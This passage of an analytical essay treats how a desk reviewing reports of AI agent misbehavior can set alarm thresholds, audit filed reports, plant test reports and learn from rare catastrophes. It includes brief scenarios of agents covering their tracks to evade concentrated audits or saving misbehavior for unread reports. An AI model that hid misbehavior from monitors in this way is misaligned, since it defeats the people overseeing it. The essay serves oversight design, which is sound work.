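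Shendruk objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific although no data support them. This is a fair criticism of their precision, but the desk still relies on a probability even if it declines to name one. If it keeps its criterion at 1 and considers a miss 450,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it is acting as though the yearly risk were about 0.22%.

### How little a quiet record teaches

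It would help if these estimates narrowed as years passed. Statisticians use the rule of three to bound the probability of an event that hasn't happened yet. The chance that an event with constant probability r never happens in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after n trials without the event, one can say with 95% confidence that its probability per trial is below about 3/n.

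Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 30%. (The exact figure is 26%, because the shortcut is more accurate for longer records.) Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out 0.01% would take 30,000. Counting reports instead of years gives no extra information. At 1,000 reports a year, the same ten years produce 10,000 reports without a catastrophe, which puts the upper limit at 3 in 10,000 per report, or again about 30% a year.

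Someone who already has an opinion can use Bayes' rule instead. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1% and that it is 0.01%. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.99^10, or 90.4%, in the first case and 0.9999^10, or 99.9%, in the second. Her probability for the higher risk becomes

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.999) = 47.5%

She started at 50%, so a quiet decade has barely changed her estimate. After 100 quiet years she would still give the higher risk a probability of 27%, and it would fall below 5% only after about 300 years.

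Her average estimate of the yearly risk drops from 0.505% to 0.480% over the ten years. With a d' of 2, this justifies raising the criterion by only 0.025, so ten years in which nothing happened give little reason to raise it. The reviewers in the earlier example of one-way drift raised theirs by twice that much after a single false alarm.

Even this limited inference assumes that the risk stays constant. Ten years without a catastrophe from weaker models provide little evidence about the risk from stronger ones. And if the desk raised alarms during those years, some of them may have averted a catastrophe, so the record is weaker evidence about what would happen without alarms.

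### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Some philosophers have argued that a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than this. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude that people who rely on history will underestimate the risk of events that could wipe them out, because nobody can find an event in their past that would have prevented them from existing. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not the company.)

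If a supervolcano erupts with probability 1/2 in some period on each of 2,000 planets, and intelligent life survives an eruption with probability 1/10, we would expect eruptions on 1,000 planets and survivors on 100 of them. Adding the 1,000 planets with no eruption leaves 1,100 with observers, of which 1 in 11 has an eruption in its past. The true probability is 5.5 times that share, and this ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

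Two physicists had argued that particle colliders are safe because, for about 4.5 billion years, cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon with far more energy than colliders produce, without setting off a disaster that destroys everything. Ćirković and colleagues reply, by the same reasoning, that nobody would be around to notice if such a disaster had occurred here, so the Earth's survival is not evidence that colliders are safe.

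Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, regardless of whether they could have had other evidence. In his example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where Earth's volcanoes can't harm her. Jill studies Earth's history, sees that life has survived for a long time and reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about that history. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

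On his account, the 5.5-fold correction is a case of base-rate neglect, because it ignores how unlikely survival is at the higher rate. Suppose a planet has survived eleven periods and has one eruption on record. Its eruption rate might be 1 in 2 per period (the corrected estimate) or 1 in 11 (the historical frequency). Among surviving planets, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the higher rate (39% against 10%). But only 0.14% of planets survive eleven periods at the higher rate, compared with 39% at the lower one. Together, these facts favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1, so the historical frequency was a good guide.

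Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on the disputed view that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world reject this view. Still, the calculation shows that survivors can't just multiply a historical frequency by 5.5.

The dispute matters most for long records. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and Thomas argues that this is strong evidence that natural causes rarely drive a species like ours extinct. The AI record is so short that the two sides nearly agree. In the ten-year example, someone who gave survival no weight would stay at 50%, and someone who followed Thomas would move to 47.5%. Ćirković and colleagues mainly discuss natural risks anyway, and a catastrophe that killed 10% of people would leave plenty of observers to record it.

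### Does a large enough cost mean constant alarm?

Awkwardly, the formula lets the criterion fall without limit as misses become more costly, so a bad enough catastrophe seems to justify raising the alarm on everything. Suppose someone values each life at $10 million and puts the cost of a false alarm at $100 million. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, would then be 80 million times as bad as a false alarm. With the panel's estimate for rapid progress, the best criterion would be −1.6, and the desk would halt deployment in response to 94% of harmless reports.

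Some people would accept this result, presumably including Soares, who wants companies to stop making models smarter. But reviewers who halt deployment over nearly every report are no longer sorting them. A company that believed these inputs should decide whether to deploy the model at all, and reviewers reading one report at a time are badly placed to make that decision.

One way to avoid constant alarm is to have more than two responses. American airport security sorts passengers into three groups, as Scurich and colleagues describe, who receive expedited, standard or heightened screening. The desk could similarly cut off an agent's network access when a report is worrying but doesn't justify a full halt. Suppose this costs a tenth as much as a halt and averts half as much harm. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false halt, comparing each response with the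 next milder one gives two criteria, 0.2 and 1.3:

| Score | Response | Share of harmless reports | Share of dangerous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | File the report | 58% | 4% |
| 0.2 to 1.3 | Cut network access | 32% | 20% |
| Above 1.3 | Halt deployment | 10% | 76% |

With a single criterion at 1, the desk would halt in response to 16% of harmless reports and do nothing about 16% of dangerous ones. Both figures fall, and total expected cost drops by about 15%.

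This only postpones the problem, though. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false halt, the desk should still halt agents in response to 84% of harmless reports, because cutting network access prevents only half the harm. If cutting access prevented 99% of the harm, that share would fall to 17%, but the desk would cut access in response to nearly all the remaining reports. Keeping agents off the network permanently would then make more sense than treating this as an alarm.

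A second reply is to count lost credibility as part of the cost of false alarms, because people respond less to alarms that are usually wrong. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer who studies risk, included this effect in her analysis of warning systems in the 1980s. In her model, people's response to an alert depends on what they remember of earlier ones, so the best threshold has to account for the long-term effect of false alarms on people's responses.

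A simple case shows why this can matter even when the catastrophe is as bad as anyone likes. Suppose the share of alarms that the company acts on falls in step with the false-alarm rate, from 100% when there are no false alarms to zero when every harmless report sets one off. (The relationship is made up.) The desk stops a dangerous report only if it raises the alarm and the company acts:

| Criterion | Dangerous reports that raise the alarm | Alarms the company acts on | Dangerous reports stopped |
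|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 71% |
| −0.15 | 98% | 44% | 43% |
| −1.3 | almost 100% | 10% | 10% |

The best criterion would still be 1 if only misses mattered. Ignored alarms also lead to catastrophes, so a worse catastrophe makes both misses and lost credibility more harmful. Under the milder assumption that the company still acts on half of its alarms when they never stop, the best criterion is about 0.7.

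This answers the objection better than graded responses do, but it depends on how people at the company react to alarms. If an alarm halted deployment automatically, nobody would need to be persuaded, so its credibility would matter much less until someone disconnected the system. People who find alarms annoying also have a motive to accept this argument. Before relying on it, a company should find out how often its staff ignore alarms.

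### Natural selection had more than one try

A high rate of false alarms can be sensible. If running from a rustle uses 1 unit of an animal's energy and meeting a predator does harm equivalent to losing 1,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator exceeds about 1 in 1,000, even though nearly all of its escapes may be unnecessary. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast so that it will also go off in every real fire. He uses it to explain why defenses such as fear, pain and vomiting often seem excessive.

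The principle supports a low criterion for catastrophe but doesn't determine how low it should be. Natural selection set animals' thresholds for fleeing, without any animal having to calculate its own. Predators killed animals that fled too rarely, while those that fled too often wasted energy and left fewer offspring. An animal that made a fatal miss learned nothing from it, but over many generations such deaths changed the thresholds that later animals inherited. A single civilization doesn't get this feedback, because there is no population of other civilizations whose fatal misses could correct its criterion.

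### People given the numbers still misplace the criterion

Someone also has to turn the inputs into a criterion, and people do this badly when they rely on judgment. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students run a simulated production line in which a red or green light indicated whether each product was faulty. The students set the light's threshold and could change it after every ten products. They knew the exact share of faulty products (15% or 85%) and the exact penalties, and they saw the outcome of every decision. In some batches a miss lost 120 points and a false alarm 50, and in others the penalties were reversed.

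The best threshold, measured as ln(β), differed by 1.75 between the two sets of penalties, but the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. They adjusted better to the share of faulty products, moving the threshold by 1.9 on average when the ideal shift was 3.5. This matches the earlier finding that people adjust too little, especially to payoffs, although these students didn't have to learn the payoffs from experience.

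One group also saw, for each threshold, how likely a product was to be faulty after a red light and intact after a green one. This group earned the best scores and adjusted almost perfectly to the share of faulty products, but it nearly ignored the penalties. A second experiment, with 57 students, confirmed this. It changed either the share of faulty products or the penalties, and the best threshold was the same after either change. The group that saw the probabilities moved its threshold slightly too far when the share of faulty products changed, but barely a third of the way when the penalties changed.

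The students' explanations suggest why. Many said they looked for a threshold at which one of the displayed percentages was about 95% and the other about 85%. That worked tolerably well on the production line but would fail badly at the review desk. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and d' of 2, reviewers who wanted even 80% of their alarms to be right would have to set the criterion at about 4.9 and would miss 99.8% of dangerous reports. Botzer and colleagues note that their account of the students' strategy predicts extremely high thresholds when faults are very rare, though they did not test such cases.

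They recommend deriving thresholds from a model and setting them automatically whenever possible. At a review desk, this would at least keep reviewers from choosing a criterion because the resulting percentages look respectable. The desk would still have to decide which forecasts and cost estimates to use, a choice the students never had to make.

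## Auditing cases that raised no alarm

A criterion calculated from forecasts and guesses may be badly wrong, and the alarms it produces won't reveal the error. The desk can learn more by auditing, or fully investigating, some of the reports it filed without raising the alarm. It must decide how many to audit and which ones. Computer scientists have studied this problem as "apple tasting."

### Tasting apples

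An orchard sells apples, some of which are rotten inside. A worker can taste an apple to check it, but then nobody will buy it. If the worker sends it to market untasted, the orchard doesn't find out whether it was rotten. Tasting corresponds to raising the alarm and a rotten apple to a signal, so tasting a healthy apple is a false alarm and selling a rotten one is a miss. *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) shows how to learn under these conditions. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) identifies the same structure in factory quality control and in credit card fraud, where a company gets a prompt answer only about the transactions it investigates.

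A worker who tastes only suspicious apples will never discover a kind of rot that looks healthy. The remedy is to taste some of the healthy-looking apples at random. Take a learner that changes its rule only after a known mistake and that, with full feedback, would make at most A false alarms and B misses in total. Now put it in the orchard, and have it also taste each apple it would have sold with probability r. Over T apples, its expected number of mistakes is at most

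A + r × T + B / r

The random tastings waste at most rT healthy apples. The last term is B/r because the learner discovers each miss with probability r, so it makes about 1/r misses for every one it discovers. The sum is smallest when r = √(B/T), which gives A + 2√(T × B). *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) credits this bound to Helmbold and colleagues.

Suppose B is 4. With 10,000 apples, the learner checks 2% of those it would have sold, and the bound allows 400 mistakes on top of A, or 4% of all apples. With a million apples, it checks 0.2%, and the bound allows 4,000 mistakes on top of A, or 0.4%. The error rate falls toward zero even though the learner checks less often. Without random checks, the learner could keep missing one undiscovered kind of rot forever.

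This bound treats a miss and a wasted audit as equally bad. If a miss is K times as bad as an audit, the best audit rate becomes √(K × B / T), which reaches 100% when K × B equals T. With 10,000 reports over ten years and B at 4, the desk should investigate every report once a miss is 2,500 times as bad as an audit. Most of the ratios discussed earlier for catastrophes are higher than that. Auditing every report resembles the problem of constant alarm, but it is milder because an audit doesn't have to halt anything.

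### How fast anyone can learn

How quickly mistakes accumulate depends on which rules the learner considers possible. Raman and colleagues proved that if one of those rules is perfect, the expected number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T.

The first case can arise without any audits. Suppose the desk is certain that one of 50 written rules sorts reports perfectly. If it raises the alarm whenever any rule not yet eliminated classifies a report as dangerous, it will never miss a dangerous report. Each false alarm will eliminate at least one rule, so there can be at most 49 false alarms.

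Suppose there are endless kinds of report and exactly one is dangerous. A learner with full feedback would identify it after one miss, but with one-sided feedback mistakes grow like √T. If exactly one kind were harmless, the learner could raise the alarm on everything until it found that kind, and would make only one mistake. The desk faces the harder case, because it is looking for a rare danger among many harmless kinds.

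In practice, no rule is likely to be perfect. Raman and colleagues also settled this case, which Helmbold and colleagues had left open. A learner makes at most 3√(L × T × log T) more mistakes than the best available rule, and some sequence of cases will force at least √(L × T / 8) more. L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best non-random learner when one rule is perfect and the learner sees every answer.

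Until recently, nearly all known methods relied on random checks. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) showed that a learner can do without randomness when one rule is perfect, and that its number of mistakes then grows at most like √(L × T × log T). This bound is higher than the one for random checks by roughly a factor of √(log T), which is about 3 for 10,000 cases. Random audits also keep an agent from saving its misbehavior for the reports people won't open, because it can't predict which ones those are.

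A desk with a backlog could also choose the order in which it reads its reports. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami proved in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026) that choosing the order adds a fourth possible growth rate for mistakes, at most logarithmic, for some sets of rules. In the example with one dangerous kind of report, however, mistakes still grow roughly like the square root of the number of cases.

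The chance of a check can vary from case to case. Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks a rule at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that rule were true. It therefore checks more often where those beliefs are less certain. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* offers two other methods and tests them on language models, aiming to balance the accuracy of answers against the computation they require.

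### Problems that no method can learn

Apple tasting is part of a larger theory called partial monitoring. A partial monitoring problem consists of two tables, both known to the learner. For each combination of action and outcome, one table gives the loss and the other gives what the learner observes. In each round the learner chooses an action and sees only the observation. The learner's regret is how much more it loses in total than it would have lost by always taking the best action.

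Antos, Bartók and colleagues showed in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) that problems with two outcomes fall into four classes, apart from some borderline cases. Later work extended the classification to all finite problems, as *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes. The figures below leave out constant factors.

| Class | Example | Regret grows like | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
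|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Apple tasting | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | Sorting email, with the option of asking the user for the answer at a price | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | No action reveals anything about the outcome | T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Apple tasting is easier than the email problem because tasting is sometimes the right action even when the learner doesn't need the information. In the email problem, asking the user is penalized as heavily as a mistake, so the learner asks only to get information. A desk that investigates every alarm has the easier kind of problem, but it would have the harder kind if it learned nothing from its alarms and had to do separate work to get each answer.

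A short argument shows why the last class is hopeless. If every report is harmless in one world and dangerous in another, but the learner observes the same thing in both, it must behave the same way in both, however much data it collects. If it raises the alarm on a share a of T reports, it makes aT mistakes in the harmless world and (1 − a)T in the dangerous one, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

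By these definitions, the catastrophe case is not quite hopeless, because filing a dangerous report would eventually reveal the outcome. But the theory assumes that the learner keeps playing after every loss. If a catastrophe ends the game, the learner cannot use the outcome to improve later decisions, and no other action reveals it.

### An audit plan for the review desk

Suppose for now that a signal is a report of real and serious misbehavior, which investigators can usually confirm. The desk again has a d' of 2 and starts with its criterion at 1. It receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 are signals. It files about 835 reports without raising an alarm, and between one and two of these are misses.

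Suppose staff audit each filed report with probability r. They should count each miss they find 1/r times, to account for misses in the reports nobody opened. At an audit rate of 10%, one discovered miss counts as ten. This estimate is right on average, but it may be far off in any single year. Antos and colleagues use the same correction in their learning algorithm, dividing what the learner observes by the probability of observing it.

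| Share of filed reports audited | Audits in a year | Weight of each miss found | Misses found in an average year | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 | 10 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 25% | 209 | 4 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% | 417 | 2 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 100% | 835 | 1 | 1.6 | 18% |

A small audit that finds no misses is weak evidence that misses are rare. By the rule of three, 83 clean audits are compatible with a miss rate as high as 3.6% among the filed reports, or about 30 misses a year.

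Detecting serious drift takes fewer audits than measuring the miss rate precisely. If the criterion had risen to 3, about 8 of the 997 filed reports would be misses, and 355 audits, or about one a day, would find at least one of them in 95% of years. If the criterion were still at 1, the same number of audits would find a miss in about half of years, so a single miss would not prove drift. Finding three or more would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen in about 58% of years at a criterion of 3 but only 3% of years at a criterion of 1.

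Audits also repair the learning rule that could only raise the criterion. The reviewer again raises it by Δ(false alarm) after each false alarm, and now lowers it by Δ(miss) / r after each miss that an audit uncovers. With p as the base rate, F(c) as the false-alarm rate and M(c) as the miss rate, the average movement per report is

Δ(false alarm) × (1 − p) × F(c) − r × (Δ(miss) / r) × p × M(c)

If each miss found in an audit is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited, the audit rate cancels out and the criterion settles where it would under full feedback. Staff can change the audit rate from month to month, provided that they record the chance each report had of being audited. If the steps would hold the criterion at 1 under full feedback, auditing 10% of filed reports without weighting the misses would let it rise to about 1.75, where the desk misses 40% of dangerous reports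 instead of 16%.

The repaired rule is slow, though. Holding the criterion at 1 requires a 99-to-1 ratio of steps under full feedback, but a 990-to-1 ratio at an audit rate of 10%. If each false alarm raised the criterion by 0.01, a single audited miss would lower it by 9.9, and the desk would raise the alarm on everything. If each false alarm raises it by 0.0005 instead, an audited miss lowers it by only about 0.5. But the criterion then takes roughly three years to return halfway to its resting point after a disturbance, and it typically varies by about 0.3 to either side of that point.

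All this assumes that an audit always finds the truth, but a quick automated search is another monitor with its own misses. If audits overlooked half of the misses they should have found, the criterion would settle at about 1.23 and the miss rate would be 22%, which is worse than planned but far better than uncontrolled drift.

### Where to look

Uniform auditing gives every filed report the same chance of investigation, so it wastes most of its effort. At a criterion of 1, about 59% of the filed reports score below 0, but only 14% of the misses do. Reports scoring between 0.5 and 1 make up 18% of those filed but account for 58% of the misses.

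Concentrating audits just below the criterion also lets the desk decide whether to lower it a little, without knowing its total number of misses. About 1 in 160 reports in that band is dangerous, so lowering the criterion to 0.5 makes sense if a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm.

But concentrated audits rely on the scores being roughly right. Suppose a new kind of agent covers its tracks so well that its reports score −1 on average, below the average harmless report, and that five such reports arrive each year. The desk now misses about 6.5 dangerous reports a year, of which 4.9 are disguised. The table compares three ways of spending about 106 audits:

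| Plan | Audited, scores 0.5 to 1 | Audited, lower scores | Ordinary misses found | Disguised misses found | Average weighted estimate of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13% | 13% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 6.5 |
| Concentrated | 71% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| Mixed | 25% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.52 | 6.5 |

The concentrated plan finds the most ordinary misses but badly underestimates the total. Weighting cannot correct this, because each audited report is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited, and some reports can never be audited under this plan. The mixed plan gives every report some chance of an audit. Its rates follow the standard result that, for a fixed number of audits, the estimate of the total is most precise when each case's chance of being audited is proportional to the square root of its probability of being a miss. A report near the criterion is about 6.3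 times as likely as a lower-scoring one to be an ordinary miss, so it should have about 2.5 times the chance of an audit.

Anthropic's search of its past test runs missed the fourth incident because it skipped the transcripts that contained it. Even uniform auditing can miss incidents, because it covers only the reports that reached the desk. If a monitor flagged nothing and no engineer complained, there is no report to audit.

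### Asking a mentor when one mistake can be fatal

The bounds on apple tasting allow thousands of misses as long as misses make up a shrinking share of all cases. That doesn't help if a single miss can cause an irreversible catastrophe. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each action has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 actions.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models such cases. In each round an agent sees an input, such as the details of a report, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The product of the payoffs across all rounds is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and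 its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of them.

This is impossible in general. Their Theorem 4.1 states that if the share of cases on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks to zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

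The proof places the inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time.

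Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, and the line is divided into about 31,600 sections. The danger of the wrong action is zero at the edge of a section and rises by 1 per unit of distance from the edge. The agent asks no questions in at least 97% of the sections, so it acts wrongly in about 484,000 rounds. Each wrong action has, on average, about a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but with so many of them the agent has a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds.

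Plaut and colleagues let the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of rounds. Too few sections would let the agent ask a question in every one. If there were as many sections as rounds, each would be so narrow that even the wrong action would be almost safe, and an agent that was always wrong would still have a fair chance of surviving.

### Two assumptions that reverse the result

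Theorem 5.2 gives conditions under which asking the mentor less and less often is safe. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For some such classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The other condition, called local generalization, is that answers carry over to similar cases. Applying the mentor's advice for one case to another can add danger of at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

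Neither assumption is enough alone. The example with the sections satisfies local generalization, but no fixed learnable class covers its endlessly varied patterns of safe actions. If a tiny difference between cases could make the mentor's advice fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible even for some learnable classes.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. To keep the number of mistakes low, it queries the mentor at random times and shifts weight toward the policies that agreed with the answer. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor recommended that action, which keeps each mistake mild.

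With a million rounds and inputs that vary along one dimension, the algorithm asks at random in 10% of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total added risk is about 1%. In the impossible case, each mistake was even less likely to cause a catastrophe, but there were thousands of times as many mistakes.

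*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change what they face next and who also have useful work to do. Such an agent may face two untried doors, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, and without help it cannot tell which is which. The paper first turns a learner that needs every answer into one that asks at random, using the same inverse weighting as the audit plan in the proof. It then adds the rule about unfamiliar cases. Finally, it proves that an agent that avoids catastrophe this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with the average shortfall and the share of cases in which it asks for help both approaching zero.

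The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is not ready for use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is, and the number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions along which cases vary. With ten dimensions, the formula (again ignoring constants) gives about 10^44 rounds before the agent asks in fewer than 1% of them. A desk with 1,000 reports a year would ask about most of them indefinitely. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can abstain instead of asking, for situations where nobody can serve as a mentor.

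### No mentor has seen the catastrophe

Like any other investigation, an audit can't show whether the misbehavior it confirms would have led to catastrophe. The weighted count therefore estimates only how many serious incidents the desk missed, and the repaired learning rule maintains a criterion for serious incidents. If the incidents that could lead to catastrophe look different from other serious incidents, even auditing every report would not calibrate the desk for them.

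The agent in these models never needs to see a catastrophe because it has a mentor, but it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as that mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's regret is 1 percentage point, the agent has a 59% chance. Plaut and colleagues say important applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest it may be better to avoid applications without one.

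A mentor who has never seen a catastrophe could still be safe by being cautious. In the 2024 model, only catastrophe counts, so someone who halts deployment over every report may be an excellent mentor. In the extension, such a mentor would earn little reward, and the agent would learn to do about as badly. A mentor who tries to sort the reports would have no record on catastrophes to check, so the desk would have to trust the mentor's reasoning.

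Local generalization is also harder to defend for an unprecedented danger. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. Two AI agents described in nearly identical reports could pose very different risks if one is much more capable. The assumption can still hold if the measure of distance includes capability, but someone has to know that capability matters before any catastrophe has shown it.

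These doubts affect the impossibility result less, because it holds even with a perfect mentor. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that a desk that phases out its audits will miss a catastrophe, but it does mean that no learning method can guarantee safety in every such case while the share of questions falls to zero. A company that plans to wind down its audits as its models become more reliable should be able to say which regularity it is counting on and why it expects it to hold for the next model.

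## Planted cases and near misses as substitute feedback

Even a review desk that audited every report it filed would find only a miss or two in an average year. It could get more feedback by planting made-up reports of dangerous behavior in its queue, or by studying events that nearly ended badly. Neither kind of case is a missed catastrophe, so someone has to decide how much each should count.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

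Airport screeners rarely see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener doesn't respond within a set time, the software displays a message that they missed it. It also displays a message when the screener detects a planted image or raises an alarm on a bag without one. Some systems for checked luggage also plant harmless bags, so the airport can count false alarms and correct rejections.

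Airports use the results from planted images to measure how well their screeners detect threats, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. The planted images should also affect what screeners detect. They make threats more common, and people miss a smaller share of common targets than of rare ones. They also reveal misses that screeners would otherwise never learn about. Both effects should lower the screeners' criterion.

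In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), researchers isolated the effect of learning about misses by falsely telling some participants that they had missed targets. These participants found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower criterion. The researchers think people try to keep their misses and false alarms about equal in number, so someone who hears about extra misses will accept extra false alarms to match.

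An older experiment found that the accuracy of feedback mattered very little, and clearly less than how often the feedback indicated a signal. Friedman, Carterette and colleagues (1968), in *Comparisons of some learning models for response bias in signal detection*, had 330 students listen for a faint tone in noise. In most groups, a lamp after each of the 350 trials indicated whether there had been a tone, and the students had been led to trust it. One group heard a tone on half of the trials. The "tone" lamp lit on all of those trials and on half of the others, so it came on 75% of the time. These students became about as ready to say "yes" as students who heard a tone on 75% of trials and got correct feedback. When the lamps instead failed to indicate half of the tones, students answered much like those who heard a tone on only 25% of trials. Each group had 15 students, so the experiment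 could have missed a small difference.

Under the learning rule that best fitted these results, a student's bias changed only when the student had been unsure or when the lamp contradicted what the student had heard. If reviewers learn this way, they will learn nothing from a planted report so blatant that they catch it with confidence, so planted reports need to be about as hard to judge as real ones.

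When a reviewer files a planted report without raising the alarm, the desk can truthfully tell them they missed it. The desk could avoid writing planted reports by lying to reviewers about their misses, but reviewers who found out would have good reason to ignore all later feedback.

### How many reports to plant

If the frequency of signal feedback moves the criterion regardless of the truth, a desk can use planted reports to hold its reviewers at almost any criterion, including a bad one. The desk therefore has to calculate its target from the probabilities and from how bad each kind of error is. With a d' of 2 and a base rate of 1%, a criterion of 1 is best if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the desk has chosen that criterion.

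Each year, 990 harmless reports and 10 dangerous ones arrive. Investigations reveal the false alarms, but the real misses stay hidden. The desk adds K planted dangerous reports that score like real ones, and reveals each one that a reviewer misses. A reviewer who learns from errors will settle where the upward and downward movements balance:

Δ(false alarm) × 990 × F(c) = Δ(miss) × K × M(c)

As before, F(c) and M(c) are the false-alarm and miss rates at criterion c. Suppose that one revealed miss moves a reviewer ten times as far as one false alarm. (This ratio is made up, and a real desk would have to measure it.) Solving for K gives

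K = 99 × F(c) / M(c)

| Target criterion | Planted reports needed in a year | False alarms on real reports in a year | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 or 5 | 23 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 21 | 66 | 31% |
| 1 | 99 | 157 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 457 | 305 | 7% |

The desk needs about two planted reports a week. If it planted one every two or three months, it would still be testing its reviewers, but their criterion would settle at 2 and they would miss half of the dangerous reports. If a revealed miss moved the reviewers' criterion only five times as far as a false alarm, the desk would have to plant twice as many reports to reach each target.

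The desk could also score its reviewers, deducting 1 point for a false alarm and V points for a miss. Let R be how many times worse a miss really is. For a reviewer who maximizes points, planting and scoring together give the right criterion when

(K + 10) × V = 10 × R

The left side is the number of dangerous reports in the queue, planted and real, times the penalty for missing one. If R is 99, the desk could plant 89 reports and deduct 10 points for each miss, or plant 23 and deduct 30. If R is 1,000 and the desk plants 90 reports, it would have to deduct 100 points for each miss. Heavier penalties save reading time because the desk can plant fewer reports. But the production-line experiments showed that people adjust much less to penalties than to frequencies, so a desk that relied on penalties would probably end up with too high a criterion.

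Planted reports also measure the miss rate far better than audits do. With the criterion at 1, reviewers would miss about 16 of 99 planted reports, which would put the miss rate between roughly 9% and 23%. A 10% audit would usually find no misses. There are still too few planted reports to grade individuals, though, because each of ten reviewers would see only about ten and miss one or two. Research on airport screeners likewise recommends pooling the results before judging anyone by them.

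Both the measurement and the feedback are misleading if planted reports are easier to spot than real dangerous ones. Suppose the planted reports score 3 on average and the real ones score 2. With 99 planted reports a year, the criterion would settle at 1.5. Reviewers would miss 7% of the planted reports, which looks excellent, but 31% of the real dangerous ones.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images planted in airport baggage scans look artificial, which could undermine the method. Screeners who rated a representative sample of the planted images saw artifacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Reviewers could also learn to spot invented incident reports, for example by their writing style.

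### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. It can involve something nobody anticipated, whereas a planted report contains only what its writer thought of, but it is much harder to interpret than a planted report.

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), March, Sproull and Tamuz ask how organizations learn when history gives them very few events. One way is to get more out of each event, by examining the many decisions within it and comparing several people's interpretations. Another is to treat things that almost happened as part of the record. They point out that the second method is difficult because a pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them.

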